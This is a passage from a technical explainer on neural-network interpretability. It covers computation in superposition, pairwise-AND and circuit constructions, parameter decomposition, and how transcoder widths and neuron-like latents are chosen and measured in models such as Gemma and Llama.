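The pentagon network stores five features in two dimensions and reads the same five back out. A layer computes in superposition when it produces more new features than it has neurons, where a new feature is a nonlinear function of the input, such as "French and also code". Weighted sums of existing features don't count, because a single matrix can form any number of them without neurons.

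Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, give a precise test for whether a layer has produced a feature. Let $a(x)$ be the vector of neuron activations on input $x$, and let $f_k(x)$ be 1 if feature $k$ is present and 0 otherwise. The layer represents the feature with interference below $\varepsilon$ if there is a read-off vector $r_k$ such that

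$$|\,r_k\cdot a(x) - f_k(x)\,| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every allowed input } x$$

Allowed inputs are sparse, with at most $s$ features active at once. A layer of $n$ neurons computes in superposition if more than $n$ new features pass this test. The test is stricter than requiring a threshold that separates inputs with the feature from those without it, because the next layer may be unable to use the feature if the gap at the threshold is tiny.

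### All pairs from a few neurons

The standard example is pairwise AND. The input has $m$ on/off features, and the task is to compute, for every pair, whether both are on. One neuron can compute this for one pair, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. At one neuron per pair, 100 features require 4,950 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues give each neuron a random subset of the features instead. Each neuron has weight 1 on every feature in its subset, weight 0 on the others and an offset of −1. Its output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none is active. They check whether features A and B are both active by averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

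For example, suppose there are 100 features and 3,072 neurons, and each feature is in each neuron's subset with probability 0.1. Any two features then share about 31 neurons. Suppose also that only features A, B and C are on.

- For the pair A and B, each shared neuron outputs 1, or 2 if its subset happens to contain C. The average is about 1.1.
- For A and an absent feature D, the offset cancels A's contribution. A shared neuron fires only if its subset also contains B or C, and the average is about 0.2.
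- For two absent features, a shared neuron fires only if its subset contains at least two of A, B and C. The average is about 0.03.

A threshold of one half gives the right answer for nearly all 4,950 pairs, which is more than the number of neurons.

The interference stays small because few features are active and each of them is in only a small fraction of the neurons that a given pair shares. Averaging over many neurons keeps the result close to its expected value. In the general construction, each of the layer's $d$ neurons includes each feature with probability $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$. Two features then share about $\log^4 m$ neurons, which increases with $m$. A particular third feature is in a fraction $p$ of those shared neurons, and this fraction shrinks as the layer widens. The error is at most of order $s^2\log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$. For a fixed error, the required number of neurons grows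 only as a power of $\log m$, although the number of pairs grows as $m^2$.

The layer has to be wider if the input features are in superposition. Each neuron then reads its roughly $pm$ features along directions that overlap slightly with all the others, so every active feature adds noise of about $\sqrt{pm/d}$. With $p$ near $1/\sqrt{d}$, the noise is small only if $d$ is well above $m^{2/3}$. This rough calculation agrees with the paper's abstract, which gives about $m^{2/3}$ neurons. One of the paper's theorems gives about $\sqrt{m}$ for a suitable choice of feature directions. Both figures omit logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, $m^{2/3}$ is 100, while the number of feature pairs is 499,500.

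Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights represents all the pairwise ANDs. So being able to read thousands of ANDs from a layer's neurons does not show that the network has learned to compute them. This problem affects transcoders and parameter decompositions less than a direct search for read-off vectors. A transcoder copies only what the down-projection writes to the residual stream, and causal importance in a parameter decomposition depends on the model's predictions. An AND that the rest of the network does not use should therefore add little to either count.

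### How many features a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on how many features a layer can compute by counting how much information its weights must hold. For example, a network design that can put $m$ inputs into any order needs a different setting of the weights for each order. Eight inputs have 40,320 orders, so the weights must hold at least 16 bits, and for large $m$ the requirement grows as $m\log m$. The requirement grows at the same rate for a design that can compute any chosen list of $m$ pairwise ANDs.

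If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least of order $m\log m$ weights. A layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ neurons has $n^2$ weights, which gives

$$n \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{m\log m}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad m \;\lesssim\; \frac{n^2}{\log n}$$

Here $m$ is the number of outputs, not inputs. The limit applies to networks that make some errors, and Adler and Shavit come close to it with an explicit network that needs on the order of $\sqrt{m}\log m$ neurons. Representing $m$ features without computing with them takes far fewer neurons, as few as on the order of $\log m$.

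The random-subset layer computes about $m^2/2$ ANDs with far fewer than $m$ neurons, which appears to break the limit. Adler and Shavit explain that an earlier version of the construction puts only the neurons in superposition and gives each AND its own output. Much of the information is then in the read-off vectors, one for each AND. An MLP layer in a transformer can't give each AND its own output, because its down-projection has to fit all the results back into the residual stream.

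The formula does not give an upper limit for the running example, whose MLP layers have 3,072 neurons, because the theorem leaves the leading constant unspecified. Without that constant, $n = 3{,}072$ gives about 815,000 features with logarithms to base 2 and about 1.2 million with natural logarithms. The layer's matrices are also not square, and nobody knows how many bits each weight can usefully hold. Hänni and colleagues' formulas don't fit a layer of this size well either. With 768 features, natural logarithms and every constant set to 1, their recipe for $p$ gives 0.8, so each neuron would read 80 percent of the features and the argument that a third feature seldom interferes would fail.

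Experiments on memorising facts support the general scaling and show how much the constants vary. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes a way to store $F$ facts in an MLP with on the order of $F\log F$ weights, the same order as Adler and Shavit's limit, but its capacity is still 6 to 10 times lower than that of trained MLPs. *Challenge* (2026), a post about hand-coding weights to memorise two-token sequences, also reports that the number of facts stored is roughly proportional to the number of weights, and that trained networks store more.

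### Three counts for one layer

Pairwise AND shows what the two methods should find in a layer known to compute in superposition. In the example with 100 features, the up-projection has one column per feature, containing the weights from that feature to all 3,072 neurons. Each column on its own is a rank-one matrix, and the 100 matrices sum to the up-projection. If feature D is absent, its column is multiplied by zero, so masking it doesn't change the output. If A, B and C are on, their three columns matter. If only A is on, the offset keeps every neuron at zero, so A's column can be masked too.

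Splitting the up-projection into one part per AND would work badly. A typical neuron's subset contains ten features, so A's weight into that neuron is used for nine pairs. If the weight were divided among nine parts, all nine would be necessary whenever A and one of its partners are on, because the input only exceeds the neuron's offset with the full weight. The penalty on importance therefore favours one part per input feature.

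The readout, which stands in for the down-projection, has one row for each AND. Each row is a rank-one part that, apart from small interference readings, matters only when its AND is true. The natural count is therefore 4,950 parts, though the matrix has rank at most 3,072. So the layer has a count below its number of neurons on one side and above it on the other.

A transcoder with 4,950 latents can give every AND its own latent by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ for each pair. The layer itself does not use this one-neuron-per-pair solution.

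| Counted part | Total | Active when A, B and C are on |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3,072 | about 86 |
| Up-projection subcomponents | 100 | 3 |
| Readout subcomponents | 4,950 | 3 |
| Transcoder latents | 4,950 | 3 |

With ten features on, the up-projection would use ten subcomponents, while the readout and the transcoder would each use 45 parts.

The transcoder's 4,950 latents would fit equally well if the original layer had 4,950 neurons and computed each AND separately. In this example, comparing the number of latents with the number of neurons shows whether the layer computes in superposition, because each latent corresponds to a different AND that the layer outputs. This correspondence isn't guaranteed for a transcoder trained on a language model.

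The readout count is also fragile because it relies on each AND having its own output, where a later step can discard a stray reading of 0.03 or 0.2. In a transformer, the down-projection has to write all 4,950 results into 768 shared dimensions. The stray readings of thousands of unneeded parts then add up along the same directions, and the ANDs may no longer count as separate under the mask test.

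### Whole circuits that share neurons

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extended the idea from ANDs to whole small networks, or circuits, packed into a larger one. Its error calculations for several layers were wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrected them with a somewhat different construction.

Suppose there are $T$ circuits with $d$ neurons per layer, and at most $z$ circuits are active on any input. The large network has $D$ neurons per layer, fewer than the $Td$ it would need to give every circuit its own neurons. It copies each circuit neuron onto several of its own neurons and recovers the value by averaging the copies. Linsefors and Bushnaq arrange the copies so that neurons from two different circuits never share more than one network neuron. With ten copies, a neuron from another circuit can disturb only one of them,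 which shifts the average by a tenth of the disturbance.

The weight matrix of the large network is then a sum with one term per circuit:

$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t\,w_t\,U_t$$

The matrix $U_t$ averages the copies to recover circuit $t$'s activations, $w_t$ is the circuit's weight matrix, and $E_t$ copies the result onto the next layer's neurons. The circuits' contributions sum to the layer's weight matrix, as parameter decomposition requires. But each $w_t$ can have rank up to $d$, so each layer's matrix would naturally split into up to $Td$ rank-one subcomponents, which is more than the number of neurons or circuits. To count circuits, researchers would have to group the subcomponents afterwards.

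The number of circuits that fit is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most of order

$$T_{\max} \sim \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

Doubling the width allows about four times as many circuits. As in Adler and Shavit's result, the number of weights limits the number of circuits, since $T$ circuits have $Td^2$ weights per layer and the large network has $D^2$. Bushnaq and Mendel describe this limit as the absence of superposition in parameter space.

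In practice, sharing neurons between circuits may help only in quite wide networks. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the framework with hand-coded circuits that rotate two-dimensional inputs. According to a comment on the post, the framework works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below 0.004. A network can fit $D/d$ circuits without sharing, so under this condition sharing helps only if the network is more than 250 times as wide as a circuit. If the threshold carries over, a layer of 3,072 neurons could gain from sharing among circuits of up to 12 neurons each.

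### Sixty-four circuits in eight parts

*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Alex Gibson, 2025) describes a construction in which the weight count is lower than the number of circuits, though the circuits work without error. Exactly one circuit is active at a time. The layer has a set of memory blocks, and each circuit belongs to an ordered pair of them, $(i, j)$. The input arrives in block $i$ with labels for $i$ and $j$. The weights from block $i$ to block $j$ apply the circuit's first step, and a large negative offset silences every block except $j$. The next layer sends the result back from $j$ to $i$, and later layers keep alternating between the two.

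Eight blocks of one neuron each give 8 × 8 = 64 circuits. Suppose block 3 holds the value 4, the labels select the circuit from block 3 to block 5, and the weight between those blocks is 0.5. Block 5 then receives 2. The other blocks also receive 4 times their own weights from block 3, but an offset of −100 holds them at zero. The layer needs 19 neurons by Gibson's formula, eight for the blocks and eleven for the labels. This is slightly fewer than the 21 that Bushnaq and colleagues give for the same number of circuits.

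The weights between the blocks form an 8 × 8 table, and each circuit uses one entry. The eight circuits that start from block 3 share a column, which is a single rank-one matrix that reads from block 3 and writes to all eight blocks. This matrix is important whenever any of its eight circuits is active, and the offset removes its effect on the seven blocks that should stay inactive. Splitting the table into eight columns therefore does as well as splitting it into 64 entries. Only one part is important at a time in either case, so the penalty on total importance is the same, and only an extra penalty on frequently used parts favours the 64 entries.

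Grouping the circuits by row also works, with one part for all the circuits that end in the same block, so the eight parts are not unique.

There is no clear reason for a transcoder to find 64 parts either. It could have one latent per circuit, but one per target block would produce the same values with the same number active (setting aside the units that pass on the labels). Both methods could therefore find only eight parts for the work done in the layer's blocks, even though the layer computes more circuits than it has neurons, so a low count doesn't rule out computation in superposition. The effect isn't limited to tiny layers. Gibson tested an earlier version with 16,384 circuits of width 8 in a network 1,280 neurons wide, although only for a single layer.

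### What an adversary can do with idle circuits

Ping pong avoids interference by silencing every unused block. Most constructions allow some interference, which makes the mask test harder to apply. An idle circuit should have zero activations, but its weights are still present. Signals from active circuits leak into it because the directions overlap, and its weights pass some of the leak back to shared neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq find that this is the largest error in their construction. It grows with the square root of the total number of circuits and first appears in the second layer, so a one-layer toy network does not have it.

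The square root comes from random signs. Suppose 1,000 idle subcomponents each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity in the network. With all of them in place, the contributions mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.3 in size. Random masks leave it at about that size or smaller. An adversary who can remove any of the subcomponents will remove the negative ones and keep the 500 or so positive ones, which sum to about 5, enough to swamp a signal of size 1. This can happen even if the decomposition is correct.

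VPD therefore has to do more to limit its adversary than protect the subcomponents that the predictor marks as fully important. In the published robustness test, the adversary must choose one value for each subcomponent and apply it across a batch of 128 sequences. This helps because interference changes sign from one input to another. If the signs in the example were independent across sequences, the adversary's best shared choice for 128 sequences would raise the average sum to only about 0.35, instead of 5.

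The number of search steps also matters, because divergence from the original model's predictions builds up over a longer search. Some of this divergence may be harmless interference that the adversary has aligned, and some may come from subcomponents that the predictor wrongly marked as unneeded, but the total does not show how much comes from each.

The number of subcomponents in a layer that computes in superposition will therefore also depend partly on how strong an adversary researchers choose. An adversary that can exploit all the interference makes idle parts look important, and training can avoid the resulting penalty by merging them, as it would for the features passing through $5I$. A very weak adversary allows parts that have no counterpart in the network, such as the lookup table.

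### Trained networks

All these constructions have hand-chosen weights. For a while there also seemed to be a trained example, which Braun and colleagues introduced as "compressed computation". It is the network with 100 input features and 50 neurons that SPD split into 100 up-projection subcomponents. It appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions, with a lower error than a network that computed 50 and ignored the rest.

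*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced the improvement to the residual stream. The network places its 100 features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so a little of every feature leaks into the outputs of the others. This leakage has the same effect as adding a fixed linear mixture of the inputs to the target, and the network lowers its error by exploiting that mixture. Without the mixture, the advantage over the 50-function solution disappears.

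The result changes how we should interpret SPD's 100 subcomponents. There are twice as many subcomponents as neurons, but the network probably does not compute in superposition.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave a better example in July 2026, in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection and used the fourth power of each error in the loss instead of the square. Suppose a network can either leave an error of 0.8 on each of two features, or get one exactly right and leave an error of 1 on the other. The squares add up to 1.28 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the usual loss is lower when the network leaves all the error on one feature. The fourth powers add up to about 0.82 and 1, so the new loss is lower when the error is spread across both.

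The training results followed this pattern. With squared error, the network learned 50 of the 100 features perfectly and ignored the rest. With fourth-power error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/26 that of the best solution without superposition. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does it. Each feature switches on a small set of five to seven neurons, its codeword, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard approximate inverse for a matrix that has no exact one. To check that the codeword identifies the feature, they moved the activations produced by one feature onto the codeword neurons of another, and the strongest output was always the second feature. The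 network also outputs only about 81 percent of the correct value, which reduces the leakage into the many inactive features.

The codewords resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. A much simplified copy of the network performs almost as well, with a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network. The copy uses the same codewords but has only three adjustable numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output.

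Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test parameter decomposition on this network but have not reported results. Its up-projection splits naturally into 100 parts, one column per feature, which is the same number SPD found in the earlier network. So a decomposition could give the same up-projection count for a network that computes in superposition and one that probably does not. The down-projection may be more informative, since it could split naturally into either 50 or 100 parts. A transcoder with a latent for each ReLU would have 100 latents.

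The solution also depends on how many dimensions the features enter through. It was unchanged with 1,000 dimensions, but with only 50, the error was less evenly spread and the signs of superposition were weaker. The running example is closer to the 50-dimensional case because its residual stream is narrower than its MLP layers.

Other trained networks use related mechanisms. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a one-layer network to take a small set of tokens from a large vocabulary and assign equal probability to each. The network learned a random-looking binary code for every token. Its hidden layer marks every position that appears in the code of at least one input token, and its output picks the tokens whose positions are all marked. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing set membership, works the same way. Occasionally, the input tokens together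 mark all the positions of a token that was not in the set, and that token receives a full share of the probability. The definition with a small $\varepsilon$ on every input therefore does not cover such a network, however many tokens it handles correctly.

Trained networks do not always learn the constructions that theorists propose. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on pairwise AND and found dense circuits, whereas the known constructions rely on most weights being close to zero. *Computation in Superposition* (2026), a post about a network that learns to recognise valid pairs of first and last names, found that the trained network only partly used the handcrafted mechanism. All of these networks are small and trained on artificial tasks, several of which leave little alternative to sharing neurons. A language model can also lower its loss by ignoring rare features,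 as the network trained on squared error did.

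## How is the number of transcoder latents chosen, and what do the extra ones hold?

In the pairwise AND example, 4,950 latents were the right number for a transcoder because the layer computed 4,950 ANDs. Nobody knows the corresponding number for a layer of a language model. Researchers choose the number of latents before training, usually a power of two or a round multiple of the layer's input dimension, and find out afterwards what the latents respond to.

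### Widths in use

Dunefsky and colleagues gave each transcoder 32 times as many latents as its layer had inputs. For GPT-2 small, whose MLP layers are the same size as the running example, this meant 24,576 latents for 3,072 neurons. They set the learning rate and the sparsity weight largely by trial and error, but used the same multiple for all three models they tested.

Later releases vary much more. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* have about 16,000 latents per layer, less than twice the number of neurons. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for the newer Gemma 3 models at three widths, from about 16,000 to 262,000 latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, compares these with other open transcoders and gives the layer sizes needed to work out the ratio of latents to neurons.

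| Model | Inputs | Neurons | Latents | Latents per input | Latents per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 3,072 | 24,576 | 32 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 9,216 | 16,384 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow | 4,096 | 14,336 | 32,768 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, wide | 4,096 | 14,336 | 131,072 | 32 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 2,048 | 6,144 | about 164,000 | 80 | 27 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 5,120 | 17,408 | about 164,000 | 32 | 9.4 |
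| Gemma 3 1B, wide | 1,152 | 6,912 | 262,144 | 228 | 38 |
| Gemma 3 4B, wide | 2,560 | 10,240 | 262,144 | 102 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B, wide | 5,376 | 21,504 | 262,144 | 49 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 27B, narrow | 5,376 | 21,504 | 16,384 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

All of these are overcomplete relative to the input dimension, and all but the last are overcomplete relative to the neuron count. McDougall and colleagues used the same three widths for every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so the larger models have fewer latents per neuron. If the widths were estimates of how much a layer computes, we would expect larger layers to get more latents.

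The model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, written mainly for the release's sparse autoencoders, generally recommends widths of 64,000 or 256,000. It suggests browsing the features online to see what each width offers.

### Why wider transcoders do better

The usual reason for choosing a large width is accuracy. Researchers compare transcoders at equal L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In this comparison, the best possible wide transcoder is at least as accurate as the best narrow one, because it can include the same latents and leave the rest inactive. Training may not find the best solution, but extra latents usually improve accuracy.

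In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured the effect of width in a related setting by training 35 small language models. Most had MLP layers that worked like transcoders, keeping only the 8 to 64 largest activations on each token. Widths ranged from 1 to 64 times the input dimension. The prediction loss fell roughly as a power law, by about 2.6 percent for each doubling of the width. A model with 8 active neurons had to be about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to reach the same loss. Under a power law, extra width never stops helping, so prediction loss alone doesn't determine how many latents to use.

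The other reason to use more latents than neurons is superposition. On this view, an ordinary MLP layer is a compressed version of a much wider, sparser layer in which each neuron represents one feature, and the transcoder should be about as wide as that uncompressed layer. This doesn't determine how many more latents to use. The theoretical limits are too loose to settle it, since even without their unknown constants they allow hundreds of thousands of features for the running example. Someone who chooses 24,576 latents because they expect superposition also can't use that number as evidence of it.

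### How latents split

In a wider transcoder, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent. A latent for colour words might become separate latents for "red" and "blue" and, in an even wider one, a latent for "red" in the names of wines. Researchers call this feature splitting. It lowers the error because the layer's output is slightly different for each colour, and it doesn't raise L0 as long as each token still activates only one of the new latents.

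Splitting can produce far more latents than the layer has neurons. Suppose a layer has two positive inputs and two ReLU neurons, and each neuron passes a different input through unchanged. A transcoder that can use only one latent at a time has to approximate each output with a single direction. If ten latents are spread evenly over the 90 degrees of possible directions, the worst-placed input is 4.5 degrees from its nearest latent, and the error is about 8 percent of the output's length. With a hundred latents, the error falls to about 0.8 percent.

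The transcoder uses all hundred latents, and each improves its accuracy, although the layer has only two neurons and does two things. If two latents could be active at once, two would be enough to reproduce the layer exactly. The useful number of latents therefore depends on the allowed L0 as well as on the layer.

The limit of this process is one latent per training example. Suppose all input vectors have the same length, as they roughly do after the normalisation before an MLP layer. Each input then has a larger dot product with itself than with any other input. A latent can therefore read along one training input, have an offset that keeps it inactive on all the others, and write the layer's output for that input. A transcoder made of such latents is only a lookup table, even though it has no error on its training data and an L0 of 1.

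Dunefsky and colleagues trained on 60 million tokens, so the limit for GPT-2 small could be as high as 60 million latents, one per token. Their transcoder had one latent for about every 2,400 training tokens. Testing on new text would reveal a full lookup table, because the table has no entries for inputs outside the training data, but it would not reveal milder splitting, because common phrases also occur in new text.

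### Latents for memorised inputs

A toy model by Olah shows how a transcoder can memorise an input that the original layer treats like any other. The layer computes the absolute value of each input, with two ReLU neurons per input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Trained on this, a transcoder finds almost exactly the layer's own neurons. Olah then made one fixed vector, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, account for 5 percent of the data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that adds

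$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output. For example, take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the input $p$, the latent's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, and it writes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which is the correct output. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0, …), its activation is 0. The original layer has nothing specific to $p$ and handles it with three separate neurons. The transcoder handles it with one latent instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Its latents for the three separate inputs also shifted during training so that they no longer fired on $p$.

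Olah found that these latents need both a repeated input and pressure towards sparsity, and that the product of the two determined whether they formed. They could easily form in language models too, because text from the internet contains many repeated passages. But a latent for a repeated passage isn't always a mistake, because language models probably memorise some passages themselves.

Some extra latents may be duplicates. The standard sparsity penalty adds up the activations, so two identical latents at strength 1 get the same penalty as one latent at strength 2. When Olah used this penalty and gave the transcoder spare capacity, it learned duplicates. A penalty closer to counting the active latents gave cleaner results.

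Comparing the Jacobians of the original layer and the transcoder can reveal a memorising latent. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At $p$, a small change to the first input affects only the first output of the original layer, but it affects the first three outputs of the transcoder equally. With the numbers above, the cosine similarity between the two 3×3 tables, each read as a list of nine numbers, is 0.58, whereas it would be 1 if the tables matched up to scale.

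### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for each MLP layer's own neurons among the latents of 13 open transcoders, for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. These models have gated MLP layers, so each neuron has two read directions. Inputs along the sum of these directions produce large positive activations, and inputs along their difference produce large negative ones. They therefore treat each neuron as two halves, one for each sign, so a layer of Gemma 3 4B, with 10,240 neurons, has 20,480 halves.

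A latent counts as neuron-like if its read and write directions both match those of the same neuron. A match means a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. Matches this close are very unlikely to arise by chance. In the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, the best match for a given direction among 20,480 random ones would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.1.

Neuron-like latents are a minority but are active much more often than the rest. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, they make up 6 percent of the latents and 58 percent of activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures are 37 and 83 percent. The 27B model has more neurons to match at the same transcoder width, which explains much of the difference. It also has about 97,000 neuron-like latents for 43,008 neuron halves, so many halves must have several latents each.

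Like the weights, the activations match. The matching neuron's activation predicts whether the latent fires, with a median AUC of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron-like latent fires about a third as often as its neuron.

Splitting affects some of these latents too. One neuron in layer 21 of Gemma 3 4B responds to how far along a line of text a token is. Two latents match it, and they respond most strongly at slightly different positions. This is uncommon in this model, where a matched neuron usually has two latents, one for each sign.

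To see what additional latents do, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of five widths on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, each with 64 latents active per token. They trained two copies at each width, differing only in their random starting values. A latent recurs if the other copy has one with nearly the same read and write directions.

| Latents | Neurons matched by write direction | Neuron-like latents | Recurring latents | Recurring but not neuron-like |
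|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 78% | 8,100 | 9,800 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 87% | 10,200 | 13,000 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 90% | 11,800 | 16,500 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 93% | 14,200 | 20,400 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 93% | 11,500 | 22,000 | 11,500 |

The share of neurons with a matching latent levels off at 93 percent. When the transcoder becomes about 32 times as wide, the number of recurring latents only slightly more than doubles. At a width of 1 million, roughly 98 percent of the latents don't recur.

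Transcoders use some latents for other purposes before they cover all the neurons. The narrowest one had enough latents for all 20,480 neuron halves, but three quarters of its latents weren't neuron-like. Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar in Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP layer into many small networks and uses a few of them per token. One of its layers has 131,584 neurons, so a transcoder with the usual 262,144 latents could in principle give almost every neuron one latent per sign. Their transcoder recovered only a quarter of the neurons.

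Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that the number of recurring latents, 22,000, is close to the number of neuron halves. This may be a coincidence, since about half of those latents aren't neuron-like. The number of latents that aren't neuron-like also grew much faster than the number that are, from 2,200 to 11,500.

The count is very different for transcoders trained with JumpReLU, which learn an activation threshold for each latent instead of keeping a fixed number of latents active. At a width of 262,000, they had 67,000 recurring latents, of which at most 13,000 were neuron-like. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the other 54,000 or more.

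Recurrence is not conclusive either way. Both copies train on the same text, so both could memorise the same frequent phrases without the layer doing anything special with them. Non-recurring latents may also describe the layer's behaviour correctly, if there are many equally good ways to divide it up. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that some non-recurring latents may cover different points of a continuous range, such as position within a line, in each run.

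### Do the other latents describe the layer?

Shabalin and Piotrowski give two further reasons to doubt the latents that aren't neuron-like. One comes from comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 with all the latents, the same with only the neuron-like ones, and about 0.05 with only the rest. So nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the layer on the effects of small input changes came from latents that copy neurons.

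This test somewhat favours latents that copy a single neuron over ones that blend many, because the Jacobian of an MLP layer is itself a sum with one term per neuron. Olah also cautions that superposition should add small components to the Jacobian. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, he expects one large component for the feature and nine small ones for everything else. A good transcoder should ignore the small ones, which would lower its score. But that doesn't obviously explain a score as low as 0.05.

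The other reason is that some latents change little in training. In a transcoder with 262,000 latents, the read directions of neuron-like latents ended up almost unrelated to their random starting directions. For the other latents, the median cosine similarity with the starting direction was 0.48, and many were above 0.8. Directions that stay this close to a random start are probably determined in large part by it. In the JumpReLU transcoder, however, most latents still in use had moved far from their starting directions, including those that weren't neuron-like.

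A transcoder's initial directions also influence which latents it learns. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the read directions to those of neurons, the share of latents with a read direction loosely aligned with a neuron's (a cosine above 0.5) rose from 11 to 92 percent. The transcoder reached the same loss faster. Equally accurate transcoders of one layer can therefore contain quite different latents.

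Arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B is a useful test because researchers had already traced addition in layer 18 to 28 neurons. In three transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 48, 50 and 87 latents that write to the same small set of output directions as those neurons. Even if each neuron counts as two halves, there are only 56 halves, fewer than the 87 latents in the third transcoder.

Of the 87 latents, 63 had write directions that closely matched those of neurons, and 24 did not. Removing the contributions of all 87 from the layer's output lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. Removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing only the 63 lowered accuracy to 75.2 percent, a much smaller drop than removing all 87 caused. The 24 therefore probably carry part of the same signal,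 which noticeably affects accuracy only when the 63 are also removed.

### What neurons miss

Transcoders reproduce a layer's output better than a small number of its neurons can. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons on each token and trained a linear map to correct the result. These sparse neurons still left substantially more of the output's variation unexplained than transcoders did, but they preserved the model's predictions better. This suggests that some of what transcoders capture makes little difference to the model's behaviour. The comparison isn't quite even, because the linear map's training penalised changes to the predictions and standard transcoder training does not.

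Specific word pairs are the clearest example of something that transcoder latents represent and individual neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they selected the latent from the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it, then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated that latent. It did for 75.6 percent of the pairs, compared with 0.0 percent when they repeated the test with neurons.

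Although no single neuron was specific to a pair, a classifier using eight neurons from the first layer could tell almost perfectly whether a pair was present, with an average AUC of 0.991. We would expect this if the layer computed word pairs in superposition. It could also happen without that, since researchers can read off many ANDs even from a wide random layer that never learned to compute them.

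The transcoder result is somewhat stronger evidence, because a latent is useful only if the layer's output differs when the pair is present. However, the figure depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. For Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary transcoder had latents for only 2.6 percent of the pairs. Another had latents for 21.7 percent after being trained so that smaller sets of its latents, down to about the first 20,000, also worked on their own. Both transcoders were equally good at detecting the pairs.

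On 113 classification tasks covering broader concepts such as sentiment, programming languages and toxicity, the best single neuron matched or beat the best single latent on average in every model. The advantage of extra latents may therefore be limited to narrow, rare features.

Neuron-like latents are also less common in the early layers of most of the models. In one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, they account for 22 percent of activations in the first half of the model and 53 percent in the second. The early layers may spread their computations over more neurons, which would leave a larger role for other latents. Qwen 3 1.7B is one of the exceptions, as its neuron-like latents are less active in the second half.

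In a few cases, it is possible to see how a latent combines neurons. Given the Russian word for "red" to translate, Gemma 3 4B activates three relevant neurons in layer 22. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". A transcoder for this layer has latents whose strongest activations are all on "red". The write direction of one of them is approximately

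$$0.68\,n_1 + 0.38\,n_2 + 0.15\,n_3 + 0.09\,n_4$$

where $n_1$ is the direction written by the "red" and "transparent" neuron, $n_2$ is that of the colour neuron, and $n_3$ and $n_4$ belong to two weakly active neurons. This sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the latent's write direction, compared with 0.73 for $n_1$ alone. The latent represents "red" more cleanly than any of the neurons does. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as only preliminary evidence that transcoders can untangle neurons with several meanings, partly because the "red" latents tend to fire together.

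### Recovering parts that are already known

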